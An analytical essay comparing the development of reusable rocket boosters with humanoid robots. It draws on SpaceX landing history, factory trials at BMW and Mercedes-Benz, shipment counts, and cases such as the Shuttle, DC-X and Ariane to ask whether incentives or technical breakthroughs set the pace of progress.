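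Helix 2.5 seems to work roughly this way, and it answers part of Brooks's argument. Figure describes the contributions to Index as videos and does not mention touch or force. Training on them made the robot about seven times as likely to finish a chore that involved grasping, pulling and folding. This result contradicts any reading of Brooks in which video is useless for learning to handle objects.

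The test does not refute his stronger claim that human-level dexterity needs touch data. A robot can squeeze a plush toy or a duvet twice as hard as necessary without harming it, and its cameras can show whether the cloth has moved. None of the chores involved a key, a match, a wine glass or a tight lid. The robot also had fingertip sensors during the test, and Figure has not reported how well it performs without them. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, which used training in simulation, removing touch reduced performance more than average when the hand had to turn a cube. Touch seems to matter most when the fingers have to keep changing their grip, which they do very little when making a bed.

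## Rockets and humanoids in service

SpaceX has reflown Falcon 9 boosters on paid missions since 2017. Humanoids do paid work too, but most of them go to shows, laboratories and schools, and the best-documented factory trials each covered a single task. The booster is far more reliable in service, and its makers have had far more practice to help them improve it, but service records can't establish which machine was harder to invent.

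### The crashes before the first landing

SpaceX first tried to recover Falcon 9 boosters with parachutes, but on the first two flights, in 2010, the boosters broke up in the atmosphere before the parachutes could open. The company then switched to landing on engine thrust and tested the beginning and end of the descent separately.

To test landings, SpaceX built a rocket called Grasshopper, which made eight hops in Texas in 2012 and 2013, the highest reaching 744 metres. A larger successor flew in 2014 until a faulty sensor sent it off course and its safety system blew it up.

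To test the fall from high altitude, SpaceX used boosters that had just launched a customer's payload and aimed them at the ocean. In September 2013, one survived re-entry but started to spin during its landing burn. The spin flung the propellant against the tank walls, which starved the engine, and the booster hit the water. In April and July 2014, boosters slowed almost to a stop above the sea before toppling in.

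The first four attempts to land on a ship also failed:

| Date | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| January 2015 | The steering fins ran out of hydraulic fluid, and the booster hit the deck at an angle |
| April 2015 | A sticking valve made the engine throttle late, and the booster tipped over |
| January 2016 | One leg didn't lock, and the booster fell over after touching down |
| March 2016 | The booster came in fast with little propellant to spare and hit the deck hard |

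On 21 December 2015, a SpaceX booster landed on a concrete pad in Florida after launching 11 communications satellites. In April 2016, another booster made the first successful landing on a ship, and SpaceX flew that booster again in March 2017.

If engineers can model a landing well enough, most crashes should come from parts that broke or supplies that ran out, rather than from physics missing from the model. The failed ship landings fit this fairly well, since more hydraulic fluid and a better leg lock are ordinary fixes. The 2013 spin is the best counterexample, because the propellant moved in a way that the landing equations leave out. SpaceX added legs and stronger thrusters, and the next booster it tried to bring down stayed under control.

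The sticking valve made the engine respond late, like the motor delays that ANYmal's developers had to build into their simulator. SpaceX could simply repair the valve. This kind of error is easier for a rocket company to remove because it has one engine design to get right.

### A year without a failed mission

Falcon 9 flew 165 missions in 2025, more than all the world's other orbital rockets combined, and all 165 succeeded (Wall, 2026, *Watch SpaceX set rocket-reuse record on 100th Falcon 9 launch*). Given that record, the true success rate is probably above 98 percent.

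That success rate is for delivering payloads, and landings are counted separately. In March 2025 a booster landed on its ship, caught fire and tipped over. The mission still counted as a success because the satellites had reached orbit.

The best evidence of durability comes from individual boosters. Booster B1067 first flew in June 2021 and had made 36 flights by August 2026. SpaceX had scheduled the 37th for 25 August, by which point the booster would average one flight every 53 days. It carried astronauts on its second and fourth flights. Outside customers bought 11 of the 36 flights, and the other 25 launched satellites for Starlink, SpaceX's own internet service.

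One booster's record number of flights is weak evidence about the rest of the fleet, because it leaves out boosters that crashed early. But Wall lists six boosters with at least 30 flights each. A booster with a 96 percent chance of surviving each flight would reach 30 flights only 29 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent of the time if the chance were 99 percent. Six boosters with that many flights suggest that losses are rare and that wear does not yet limit how often a booster can be reused.

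Landing a rocket is also a lesser achievement than reusing it. Two Chinese rockets landed during orbital missions in the summer of 2026, but neither had flown again by late August.

### Starship's caught upper stage

Full reuse is much less advanced. Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Catches a Starship*, describes Starship's fifteenth test flight, which left Texas on the evening of 13 November 2026. The upper stage released 26 Starlink satellites, circled Earth 14 times and returned after 22.5 hours to the launch site, where two mechanical arms on the tower caught it. Starship had first reached orbit on the previous flight, two months earlier, when SpaceX let the upper stage come down in the Pacific.

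SpaceX had hoped to catch both stages. It had caught three boosters on earlier flights, but this one diverted itself to the Gulf of Mexico. *What Elon Musk's SpaceX Starship Catch Means for Moon Missions* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the booster's engines stopped too soon. *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?* (Wall, 2026) mentions a low-fuel alarm, and Smith writes that the guidance system found the booster out of position. All three explanations could be true, and SpaceX was still investigating. SpaceX lost the booster, but the diversion protected the tower, which would have taken much longer to replace.

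The caught stage had not flown again by mid-November. Two days after the catch, Gene (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is already planning a bigger Starship* that the stage could fly again within weeks. Before reflying it, SpaceX has to find out what the flight did to the engines and heat shield. As Greenwood notes, the catch showed that the stage could survive re-entry and return to the tower, but not that it was fit to launch again.

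The heat shield is the main test, and earlier experience suggests that passing it could take a while. NASA's shuttles returned from orbit 133 times but needed long repairs between flights. Even Starship's booster, which gets far less hot, has reflown only twice, after gaps of about four and seven months.

SpaceX first caught an upper stage nearly eleven years after its first Falcon 9 landing, despite having far more money available. That gap supports treating full reuse as a separate problem from booster reuse.

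### Figure 02 at BMW

The best-documented humanoid job so far was at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. According to BMW Group, the Figure 02 robot spent ten months in 2025 lifting sheet-metal parts and placing them for welding, working ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. It moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours and helped build more than 30,000 cars.

This averages 72 parts an hour. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that the robot had to load three parts per cycle, each within 5 millimetres of the right place. BMW's line required a cycle every 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading, but 72 parts an hour is only 24 cycles, or one every 150 seconds. The robot may have kept up whenever the line was running and stood idle when it stopped, or it may sometimes have been too slow. The totals aren't enough to tell which.

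Figure wanted its robot to load all three parts correctly in more than 99 percent of cycles, without a human having to pause or reset it during a shift. The company's account doesn't include how often the robot met these targets. Without a failure count, the part count shows that the robot did a lot of work, but not how much help it needed.

BMW found that movements trained in the laboratory transferred to the production line faster than expected, which is encouraging for the handling of rigid parts in known positions. The company also says that the robot worked safely and that company safety staff were involved from early on, but it doesn't describe how it kept people and the robot apart.

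In the next job, Figure 03 will take unsorted parts out of large containers and arrange them on a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them, according to Torka in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*. This is harder than loading a welding fixture because the robot has to find each part in a jumble.

BMW's plant in Leipzig, Germany, shows how long it takes to introduce even a robot that already works. The company is testing AEON, a humanoid on wheels made by Hexagon. It first tested the robot in the factory in December 2025, after a theoretical assessment and laboratory trials. It planned a second factory test for April 2026 and the pilot for that summer. A general-purpose humanoid would be valuable largely because it could skip most of these steps.

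### Gemini Robotics 2.5 at Mercedes-Benz

Google DeepMind has published a success rate for a similar job. In November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a vision-language-action model that the company had tested on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The model controlled Apollo 2, a humanoid made by the American company Apptronik. The robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. Another AI model tracked the whole job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

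The robot succeeded 96 percent of the time. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), Google called this a proof of concept and did not disclose the number of trials, their length or the pace of the line. The number of trials matters because 24 successes in 25 would make a true success rate anywhere from 80 to nearly 100 percent plausible, while 480 in 500 would narrow the range to about 94 to 98 percent.

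Even if the 96 percent success rate is reliable, it applies to only one task, and Google's other results show how much the rate depends on the task. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) lists laboratory scores for Gemini Robotics 2.5. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives scores for the previous model, which Google tested on an Apollo with five-fingered hands.

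| Task | Model | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting brackets at Mercedes-Benz | 2.5 | 96% |
| Closing a toolbox | 2.5 | 93% |
| Taking a cup off a hook and putting it on a table | 2.5 | 75% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | 2.5 | 52% |
| Unscrewing a light bulb | 2 | 92% |
| Tying a rubbish bag | 2 | 44% |
| Screwing in a light bulb | 2 | 36% |

The most informative example is the light bulb, which the robot removed in 92 percent of attempts but installed in only 36 percent, using the same hands and the same bulb. Unscrewing a bulb mostly requires the fingers to keep turning, while screwing one in also requires them to line it up with the socket and catch the thread without jamming it. The hardware could turn a bulb, so the difference probably lies in controlling the contact.

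Progress has been quick. On the same toolbox task, Gemini Robotics 2.5 scored 93 percent, while the baseline model Google used never succeeded. These comparisons need care, because the baseline also scored zero with the dustpan, whereas Gemini Robotics 2 had scored 32 percent on a dustpan task a few months earlier. Google must have changed the task, the robot or the baseline.

### What 96 percent means on a production line

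Mercedes-Benz's line has no published pace, but BMW's can give a sense of scale. At 72 parts an hour, a robot handles 576 parts in an eight-hour shift. If it succeeds with 96 percent of them, the number of failures is

$$576 \times 0.04 \approx 23$$

The pace comes from Figure 02 and the success rate from Apollo 2, so this doesn't describe either factory. It does show how quickly small percentages add up:

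| Success per part | Failures in eight hours | Average working time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 23 | 21 minutes |
| 99% | 6 | 83 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.6, or about one every two shifts | 14 hours |
| 99.99% | 0.06, or about one every 17 shifts | 139 hours |

Figure's target was 99 percent success per cycle. Each cycle involved three parts, so the target required about 99.7 percent success per part. A robot that met it would have about two bad cycles in eight hours. To complete nine shifts out of ten without a bad cycle, it would need 99.98 percent success per part.

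How much 23 failures a shift matter depends on whether they stop the line. If each takes two minutes to fix and the robot is filling containers away from the line, a worker loses 46 minutes a shift, and one person could look after several robots. If every failure stops the line, the whole factory loses those 46 minutes.

Retrying can help more than a better first attempt. If a robot places 96 percent of parts on its first attempt, notices each failure, and succeeds at the same rate on its second, it leaves only 0.16 percent of parts undone. That reduces 23 failures to about one. Assuming the same success rate is reasonable if a bracket slipped, but not if it is stuck under another one. The robot also has to recognize its mistake, and a part that looks right but sits a centimetre out of place is easy to miss.

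Rockets and humanoid robots need different kinds of reliability. Falcon 9 made 165 launch attempts in 2025. A robot working at BMW's pace makes that many attempts at its task in two hours and 18 minutes, so it could match Falcon 9's record over 165 attempts and still fail every day. A single Falcon 9 failure, though, can destroy a satellite and ground the rocket for weeks.

### One task or many

Engineers can quickly improve a robot's performance on a repeated task because the failures repeat too. If most of the 23 failures involve one awkward bracket, engineers can train the robot on that bracket or redesign the bin. Repetition also exposes weak parts, as it did with Figure 02's forearm. In a home, each of 23 failures could have a different cause, and engineers can't redesign the kitchen to suit the robot.

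Testing is also slower in homes than in factories. To be 95 percent confident that a machine succeeds at least 99.9 percent of the time, its makers need about 3,000 successes in a row. At BMW's pace, that takes 42 hours, or roughly one working week. A household robot that empties a dishwasher once a day would need more than eight years in one home. A fleet in 1,000 homes could do it in three days, but the company would have to repeat the test for other chores, such as laundry.

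Falcon 9's count of successes is impressive for a rocket, but it can't show 99.9 percent reliability by itself either. That would take 3,000 flights, or 18 years at 165 flights a year. SpaceX also relies on inspections, engine tests and measurements from every flight, which can reveal a weakness before it causes a crash.

A robot that is reliable on single tasks can still fail often over a full day. If it did 20 household tasks a day, each with a 96 percent chance of success, it would fail at least one on 56 percent of days. Nobody has published a success rate close to 96 percent across a wide range of household tasks. In unfamiliar homes, Figure's Helix 2.5 completed 56 percent of its attempts at three chores.

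Like a Falcon 9 booster, Figure 02 at BMW does a specialized job in a prepared place, so it is a fairer comparison than a household robot. By that comparison, humanoids seem to be a few years behind boosters, and their remaining problems look like ordinary engineering. The gap is much wider for general-purpose humanoids, which have no service record to compare.

### Production lines and conditional orders

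Tesla has started making humanoids before showing that they can do a job reliably. Owens (2026) reports in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* that the company has begun "early production" of Optimus and plans to ship robots to customers in 2027, first for industrial work. Musk said that most of a production line able to make a million robots a year was already in place, and that reaching that rate would probably take a year or longer.

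A million robots a year is one every 32 seconds, day and night, and about 20 times the rate at which the whole industry shipped humanoids in the first nine months of 2026. An unfinished production line can show that Tesla is willing to spend money on Optimus, but it can't show whether the robot's hands work.

The logistics company GXO has been more cautious. It has worked with Apptronik since 2024, and the two now plan to put up to 1,000 Apollo robots in warehouses over four years, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). The number depends on whether the robots meet agreed productivity and safety targets in trials that start in 2027. The companies will assess picking, packing, sorting and moving boxes separately.

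GXO, which has thousands of warehouse workers, has seen Apptronik's robot up close for two years and considers it promising, but still wants proof for every task. GXO would also pay for the robots as a service instead of buying them, which leaves Apptronik with more of the loss if they break down or sit idle.

### What shipment counts measure

Companies shipped more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months of the year, according to estimates from the research firm Counterpoint reported in 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). Robots for parks, shops and other public places accounted for most of the third-quarter growth.

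No one knows exactly how many humanoid robots have shipped. For the first half of the year, Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 worldwide and the research firm Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). Another firm, IDC, put China's shipments at more than 19,000, or 77.9 percent of the total, in TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026), which implies about 24,400 worldwide. The estimates may differ partly because they define humanoids differently. Counterpoint's figures appear to include wheeled machines such as Galbot's, which a stricter definition might exclude.

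The market also changes fast. The Chinese company Agibot's share of humanoid shipments fell from 43 percent in the first half of the year to 28.8 percent in the third quarter, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*.

All the counts agree that shipments are growing quickly. What the robots do is more relevant here, and 杨 (2026), in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*, gives Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half:

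| Use | Share of shipments |
|---|---|
| Shows, research, education and data collection | More than 60% |
| Guiding visitors and retail | About 19% |
| Manufacturing | 13% |
| Logistics | 5% |

If the total was 22,000, roughly 4,000 robots went to factories and warehouses. That is a real market, and both shares were rising. But a dancing robot can perform without handling anything, laboratory robots are there for people to study, and some of the robots collecting data produce recordings to train other robots. These robots should not be counted as evidence of useful physical work, just as Grasshopper's test hops should not be counted as satellite launches.

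A robot is shipped before it starts work, while a rocket lands near the end of a completed mission. A proper comparison of the two industries would require robot companies to publish hours worked, tasks completed and the number of times a person stepped in. Repeat orders would also help, because a customer who buys more robots after a year has seen how often they fail.

### Who paid for the tests

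Practising landings was unusually cheap for SpaceX because its customers paid for the launches. A booster finished its part of the launch within three minutes of liftoff, and other companies then let theirs fall into the sea. SpaceX used its boosters for landing tests, so each crash destroyed a stage that was already paid for and would otherwise have been thrown away. On all four flights that ended in failed ship landings, the customer's payload still reached orbit.

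SpaceX paid for Grasshopper, the landing ships, the legs and the fins, and gave up some payload capacity for the tests. Musk has put the cost of developing reuse at about $1 billion. But without the paying missions, the company would have had to build and launch a rocket for every landing attempt.

Starship began without this advantage because its early test flights had no customers, but it is starting to gain it. Flight 15 delivered 26 of SpaceX's own satellites before the upper stage returned, and the satellites would have been just as useful if the catch had failed.

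When a booster missed its landing ship, the satellite was already on its way, so the failed experiment didn't affect the paid job. Humanoid companies can't separate the two as easily, because a robot that drops a bracket in a factory has failed at the work the customer is paying for. They have therefore relied heavily on investors and on customers who can tolerate failures.

Unitree has benefited from such customers. It shipped more than 7,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and has a strong position in research and education. 杨 attributes its Shanghai stock-market listing to sustained profits. Sales to laboratories have helped pay for better motors and legs, much as satellite launches paid for SpaceX's landing tests. But SpaceX's paying flights also gave it practice at exactly the task it wanted to master, while selling robots for research and dancing gives Unitree little practice at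 housework.

1X comes closer to SpaceX's arrangement by offering remote helpers to NEO's owners. The customer gets a clean kitchen even when the robot's own software would have failed, and 1X can learn from the session if the owner allows it. A count of completed chores would measure the helpers as well as the robot, so it is more useful to track how much help each robot needs.

That number also determines whether the arrangement can cover its costs. When 1X opened orders in October 2025, it offered NEO for $20,000 or $499 a month. If a helper costs $30 an hour, Agility's figure for a human worker, the monthly fee covers less than 17 hours of help, or about 33 minutes a day, even if none of it goes toward the cost of the robot.

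## Incentives and technical breakthroughs in the historical record

History partly supports the idea that weak incentives delayed reusable rockets. An experimental rocket built mostly from existing parts landed upright in 1993, and Europe decided against a reusable rocket in 2014 because it expected too few launches to pay for one. But rivals with plenty of money and a strong reason to copy Falcon 9 needed about ten years to land a booster. Large sums have gone into humanoids only since about 2023, so their shortcomings don't yet show that they need a technical breakthrough.

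### The Space Shuttle had the money

NASA set out to make spaceflight cheap through reuse long before SpaceX existed. The Space Review describes the first design of the Space Shuttle as fully reusable. Both stages would land on a runway and be ready to fly again within a week, at $10.5 million a mission in 1972 dollars. Then the Nixon administration cut NASA's budget, and the agency switched to a simpler design that threw away its large fuel tank on every flight.

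The financial case for the Space Shuttle depended on frequent flights. In 1972, according to GAO, the auditor for the US Congress, NASA planned 581 flights and expected to save $5.2 billion compared with expendable rockets. A year later it planned 779 flights and expected to save about $16 billion. Pielke (2011), in *Space Shuttle Costs*, counted only 131 flights by the end of 2010, at a total cost of $192 billion in 2010 dollars, or about $1.5 billion each.

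Pielke's yearly figures help explain the difference. NASA spent $4.14 billion in 1997, when the Shuttle flew eight times, and $3.87 billion in 1999, when it flew three times, so it saved only about $53 million for each flight it cut. Most of the budget went on staff and buildings that NASA paid for whether or not the Shuttle flew. Jones (2018), in *The Recent Large Reduction in Space Launch Cost*, cites an estimate that launch operations alone took 10,000 contractors and 1,000 civil servants.

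By this crude measure, an extra flight cost about as much as NASA had promised. That was about $15 million, according to Michigan Public's *Shuttle legacy grand though not what was planned* (2011), or roughly $65 million in 2010 dollars. But NASA had also promised 48 flights a year, and the most it flew was nine, in 1985.

Both technology and incentives contributed to the Shuttle's problems. Jones, who works at NASA, blames its cost largely on refurbishing it between flights. More customers would not have made the heat shield quicker to repair. He also quotes a US Air Force study, according to which NASA had little reason to cut staff because its support in Congress depended on jobs in members' districts.

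Jones also shows that rockets can become cheap without reuse. In 2018, when SpaceX had reflown only a few boosters, Falcon 9 carried cargo to low orbit for $2,720 a kilogram, compared with $54,500 for the Shuttle. He attributes the lower price mainly to SpaceX's management, simple design and practice of making its own parts. NASA used its cost model to estimate that developing Falcon 9 under a traditional contract would have cost $1.38 billion, while SpaceX spent about $443 million. This is good evidence that weak incentives had kept launches expensive, but little evidence about whether engineers could have landed a booster earlier.

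### DC-X landed in 1993

The best evidence that they could have is DC-X, a small experimental vehicle that McDonnell Douglas built under a $59 million contract. On its first flight, in August 1993, it rose 46 metres, moved 107 metres sideways and landed on its tail, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Black Day at White Sands*.

McDonnell Douglas built the DC-X largely from existing hardware (Butrica, 2001, *The Spaceship that Came in From the Cold War*). The flight electronics came from fighter planes, some valves came from old missiles, and workers bought hinges at local hardware stores. The engine was an existing one modified to throttle in the atmosphere. In June 1996, a ground crew of 15 flew the vehicle twice within 26 hours.

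DC-X's backers wanted cheap launches because they hoped to put a large system of missile interceptors into orbit. The end of the Cold War removed most of that demand. Pentagon officials tried to move $27 million of the project's money, nearly half its total, to another rocket. In July 1996, one of DC-X's four legs failed to extend, and the vehicle fell over and exploded. NASA had no money to repair it and preferred its own project, the X-33, which it cancelled after spending $922 million.

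The DC-X program had no customers, and it lost its only vehicle to a leg fault. SpaceX lost a booster to a similar fault in January 2016 and crashed another in March, but it had more boosters as well as paying customers, and it landed a booster on a ship in April.

Steady funding might therefore have produced a landed booster years before 2015, though probably not in the 1990s. DC-X never climbed much above 3 kilometres, so it didn't have to survive re-entry or relight its engine while falling from space. JPL's method for calculating the best path to a landing site was also more than a decade away. DC-X's backers ultimately wanted a rocket that could reach orbit without dropping any stages, which Smithsonian magazine describes as beyond the technology of the time and still out of reach.

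### Why Europe turned down reuse

The European Space Agency (ESA) began its Ariane 6 programme in December 2014, a year before the first Falcon 9 landing, according to *Ariane 6*, by the French space agency CNES. ESA chose an expendable rocket. SpaceDaily reports that it did not think reuse was worth the extra cost and time.

Jan Wörner, who later headed ESA, explained the reasoning in remarks quoted in Stratechery's *Elon Dreams and Bitter Lessons*. If a rocket makes $F$ flights a year and each booster can fly $U$ times, the factory builds

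$$B = \frac{F}{U}$$

boosters a year. With ten flights a year and ten uses per booster, it builds one. It still needs its tools, buildings and skilled workers, so that one booster has to pay for all of them. Alain Charmeau, who ran the company that makes Ariane, did the same calculation and said he couldn't tell his teams, "Goodbye, see you next year!" He thought reuse would need about 30 launches a year to pay, according to *Ariane chief seems frustrated with SpaceX for driving down launch costs*.

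A rough example shows how much the launch rate matters. Suppose an expendable rocket costs 100 units per launch at ten launches a year, and 70 of those units go on the booster, the share that the Chinese company LandSpace gives for the cost of building its own rocket. Suppose half of the 70 pays for a factory that costs the same however many boosters it builds. A reusable version flies each booster ten times and spends 7 units on servicing it for each flight. It also carries 23 percent less, which is the reduction for Falcon 9 implied by Hackaday's figures. The cost of launching the same total payload is then:

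| Launches a year | Reusable boosters built a year | Cost with expendable boosters | Cost with reusable boosters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 100 | 98 |
| 30 | 3 | 77 | 68 |
| 100 | 10 | 69 | 57 |

At ten launches a year, reuse saves 2 percent, so recovering its development cost would take a very long time. At 100 launches a year, it saves 17 percent on ten times as many launches. Wörner and Charmeau's argument was therefore reasonable for the market they expected, and it did not depend on whether landing was possible.

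The result depends heavily on the assumptions about lost payload and servicing costs. Many satellites don't fill a rocket, and if the lost payload doesn't matter, reuse saves about a quarter even at ten launches a year. Servicing matters even more. If it costs half as much as the original booster, reuse is more expensive than throwing boosters away, even at 100 launches a year. The Shuttle had roughly this problem. According to Jones, SpaceX said that refurbishing the first booster it reflew had cost "substantially less than half" the price of a new one.

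Past experience also made Europe cautious. In Satellite Observation's *CNES director of launchers talks reusable rockets* (2018), the director explains that Europe had built its Ariane business on the Shuttle's failure to become cheap. He also says only around 25 satellites a year were open to competition worldwide.

Critics reply that Wörner treated demand as fixed. Stratechery argues that cheap launches create new customers, and that the extra launches make the rocket cheaper still. SpaceX created demand partly by becoming its own customer. By 5 September 2026, it had launched 80 missions that year for its Starlink internet service, according to Spaceflight Now, while Europe has been planning for no more than ten Ariane 6 launches a year.

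Starlink answers Wörner's objection, but it would have been hard for ESA to copy. Someone had to pay for thousands of satellites before knowing whether people would subscribe, and ESA was not going to start an internet company. Demand for launches has since reached Europe anyway. Aviation Week's *ESA Studies Doubling Ariane 6 Flight Cadence* reports that ESA is considering 12, 15 or 20 launches a year because companies want to launch large constellations. In the example above, reuse would save about 9 percent at 20 launches a year.

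Europe also lacked some of the technology. The Assemblée nationale's *Reusable space launchers*, a briefing for the French parliament, points out that Europe had no powerful, reusable engine with adjustable thrust and had not mastered bringing a stage back. But ArianeGroup's president, André-Hubert Roussel, said the company would not have adopted reuse even if it had had all the technology, according to de Selding's *ArianeGroup*. This is the most direct support for the incentive explanation, although a company that has fallen behind has a reason to say it never wanted to compete.

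### How long rivals took to follow

In 2013 Richard Bowles of Arianespace, which sells Ariane launches, told an industry meeting in Singapore that he considered reusability a dream. When the moderator asked what Arianespace would do if SpaceX succeeded, he answered, "Whatever they can do we can do." If reuse had required only a strong enough incentive, other companies should have achieved it soon after Falcon 9 landed.

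SpaceX's competitors took about a decade to match its recovery of orbital rocket boosters. Blue Origin landed a New Glenn booster on 13 November 2025, by which time SpaceX had made 532 landings (Wicho, 2025, *Blue Origin consigue recuperar la primera etapa de su cohete New Glenn*). China made its first two booster recoveries in the summer of 2026 (Connor, 2026, *China retrieves booster in reusable rocket breakthrough*; Scientific American, 2026, *China successfully lands its Zhuque-3 rocket, rivaling Blue Origin and SpaceX*).

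| Rocket | First booster recovery | Time after Falcon 9 | How many tries it took | First reflight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Glenn (Blue Origin) | 13 November 2025 | 9 years 11 months | Two | 19 April 2026 |
| Long March 10B (Chinese state) | 10 July 2026 | 10 years 7 months | One | Not by 20 November 2026 |
| Zhuque-3 (LandSpace) | 19 August 2026 | 10 years 8 months | Two | Not by 20 November 2026 |

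Much of the ten-year lag went into building a rocket to land, so the lag alone does not show that landing a booster is very difficult. Ariane 6 took nine and a half years from the start of the programme to its first flight, even though its makers were experienced and did not have to design it to land. Once the new rockets were flying, their makers quickly learned to recover them. Long March 10B succeeded on its first flight, and LandSpace went from a crash to a landing in eight months. SpaceX, which went first, had needed many more attempts.

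Of the two Chinese rockets, Long March 10B descended into a net at sea, while Zhuque-3 landed on legs in the desert. Their makers succeeded within six weeks of each other, which suggests that both were refining methods engineers already broadly understood.

Blue Origin is the best evidence that incentives weren't enough. It landed New Shepard, a rocket that reaches space but not orbit, four weeks before the first Falcon 9 landing (Weitering, Howell and Malik, 2026, *On this day in space! Nov. 23, 2015*). The company had the fortune of its founder, Jeff Bezos, and a strong motive, since reuse is vital to New Glenn's business case according to The Space Review's *The great launch constraint*. It still took ten more years to land an orbital booster. No method was obviously missing, so most of that decade must have gone to development, which can be slow even when money is plentiful.

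SpaceX also gave its rivals proof that reuse worked, which neither money nor theory could provide. Proof mattered because a company won't spend money on an idea it doesn't believe in, however large the potential reward. *SpaceX Co-Founder Tom Mueller* (Morris, 2017) reports that Mueller, who led SpaceX's engine development, said the big launch companies ridiculed SpaceX at first and later came round to reusable rockets.

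A company still has a lot to learn after landing a booster. Blue Origin reflew its first recovered booster and landed it again (Reuters, *Blue Origin marks first landing of reused New Glenn rocket booster*, 2026). Then a New Glenn exploded in late May, and the company was still analysing the explosion a month later (Spaceflight Now, *Blue Origin outlines return to flight logistics for its New Glenn rockets*, 2026).

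LandSpace has been more cautious. It took apart all nine engines from its recovered booster, serviced them and fired them again on the ground. One of its managers said the hardest decision was how much to inspect, because only real flight data can show which parts are safe to leave alone (Chu, 2026, *All 9 recovered engines from China's Zhuque-3 reusable rocket pass acceptance tests*). Rivals have to collect this kind of knowledge themselves, even though they can copy the shape of a landing leg from a photograph.

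### Money for humanoids

Investment in humanoid robots is recent. Figure, founded in 2022, raised $70 million in 2023, $675 million in 2024 and more than $1 billion in 2025. The 2025 round valued the company at $39 billion, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt robot vacuum maker iRobot*. That was about 15 times its valuation in early 2024.

The Chinese government has also made humanoids a priority. In 2023 its industry ministry set a goal of mass production by 2025. In March 2025 the government announced a fund for robotics, AI and other technologies, meant to attract about 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion) over 20 years. By November 2025, China had more than 150 humanoid makers, and its economic planning agency was warning of a bubble.

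Brooks thinks most of this money is being wasted. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that he suspects a fifth of it would achieve more if it all went to university researchers. If he is right that dexterity needs a better way to represent touch, spending more on the same methods won't help.

Honda's ASIMO seems to support him. Honda, a large, profitable company with excellent engineers, began working on walking robots in 1986, showed ASIMO to the public in 2000 and stopped developing it in 2018. ASIMO could walk, run and climb stairs, and a later version could unscrew a bottle and pour a drink. It gave many demonstrations but never became a product that could do useful jobs.

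Honda probably needed a breakthrough, at least in control. Its engineers had to design ASIMO's movements largely by hand. Neural networks trained in simulation began to work well on real legged robots only in about 2019, the year after Honda stopped developing ASIMO. They also needed computing power that nobody had for most of the time Honda was working on it. Today a small research group can train a Unitree G1 to cross stepping stones. Because ASIMO came before these methods, its failure isn't good evidence about robots that use them.

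The failure of heavy spending to produce general-purpose humanoid robots doesn't prove that they need a technical breakthrough, since the same reasoning would have been wrong about reusable boosters. By 2010 NASA had spent $192 billion on the Shuttle without making launches cheap, and an observer could easily have concluded that cheap reuse needed a new discovery. SpaceX landed a booster five years later, partly because it chose an easier problem, as a booster doesn't need a heat shield like the Shuttle's. Humanoid makers could similarly start with factory work and leave fragile objects until later.

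Some obstacles seem to come more from a lack of suppliers than from a lack of scientific knowledge. Musk said in September 2025 that Tesla had to create its own supply chain for Optimus because the parts "could not actually be bought for any amount of money", according to *Only Starship's Harder* (Sri, 2025). That doesn't show that the parts required a breakthrough, because suppliers had no reason to develop actuators for humanoids when hardly anyone was building them. SpaceX had a similar problem with slow, expensive suppliers, and Mueller says it began making most of its own parts. Tesla's difficulty with hands is more serious, because making a part in-house doesn't guarantee that it will last.

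Companies can also buy data. Figure paid $15 million for the recordings in Index, a tiny sum for a company of its value, and the recordings made its robots far better at chores in unfamiliar homes. Development usually involves steady improvement with more data, though Figure has so far shown that steady improvement only for prediction error.

In *Former NASA Robotics Chief*, Ambrose (2026) blames incentives for the slow spread of robots. He argues that US tax credits reward companies for inventing robots but not for putting them to work. A manufacturer that spends $800,000 on installing a humanoid gets about the same credit as one that buys a forklift. Ambrose, who used to lead robotics at NASA, now works for alliant, a consultancy that advises businesses on tax credits, so he has a professional interest in the issue.

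His own examples suggest that ability is the larger problem. He cites a Stanford report in which robots that succeeded nearly 90 percent of the time in controlled simulations completed only 12 percent of real household tasks. He also complains that Figure 02 spent ten months at BMW doing a single job. A tax credit might persuade a factory to try such a robot sooner, and the trial would produce useful data, but the credit wouldn't make a household robot with a 12 percent success rate worth buying.

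### Where the distinction still holds

The distinction between breakthroughs and development is much more useful for individual parts of a machine than for a whole rocket or robot. Falcon 9 combined known engines and structures with a landing method that engineers had worked out only in the previous decade, and it took years of crashes to get the parts working together. An explanation based only on incentives leaves out most of what SpaceX's engineers did.

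Full reuse is an even clearer exception. SpaceX has a strong incentive to develop a heat shield that can fly again without long repairs, and NASA wanted one for the Shuttle half a century ago. Money and motive haven't been enough so far. The solution may require a new material or a new way of using existing ones, so progress in rocketry can also depend on technical breakthroughs.

For humanoids, batteries and suppliers look like development problems. Walking used to need a breakthrough and now mostly needs refinement. Durable hands probably also need development, though it will take longer. Handling delicate or unfamiliar objects is the main problem that could still need a new method.

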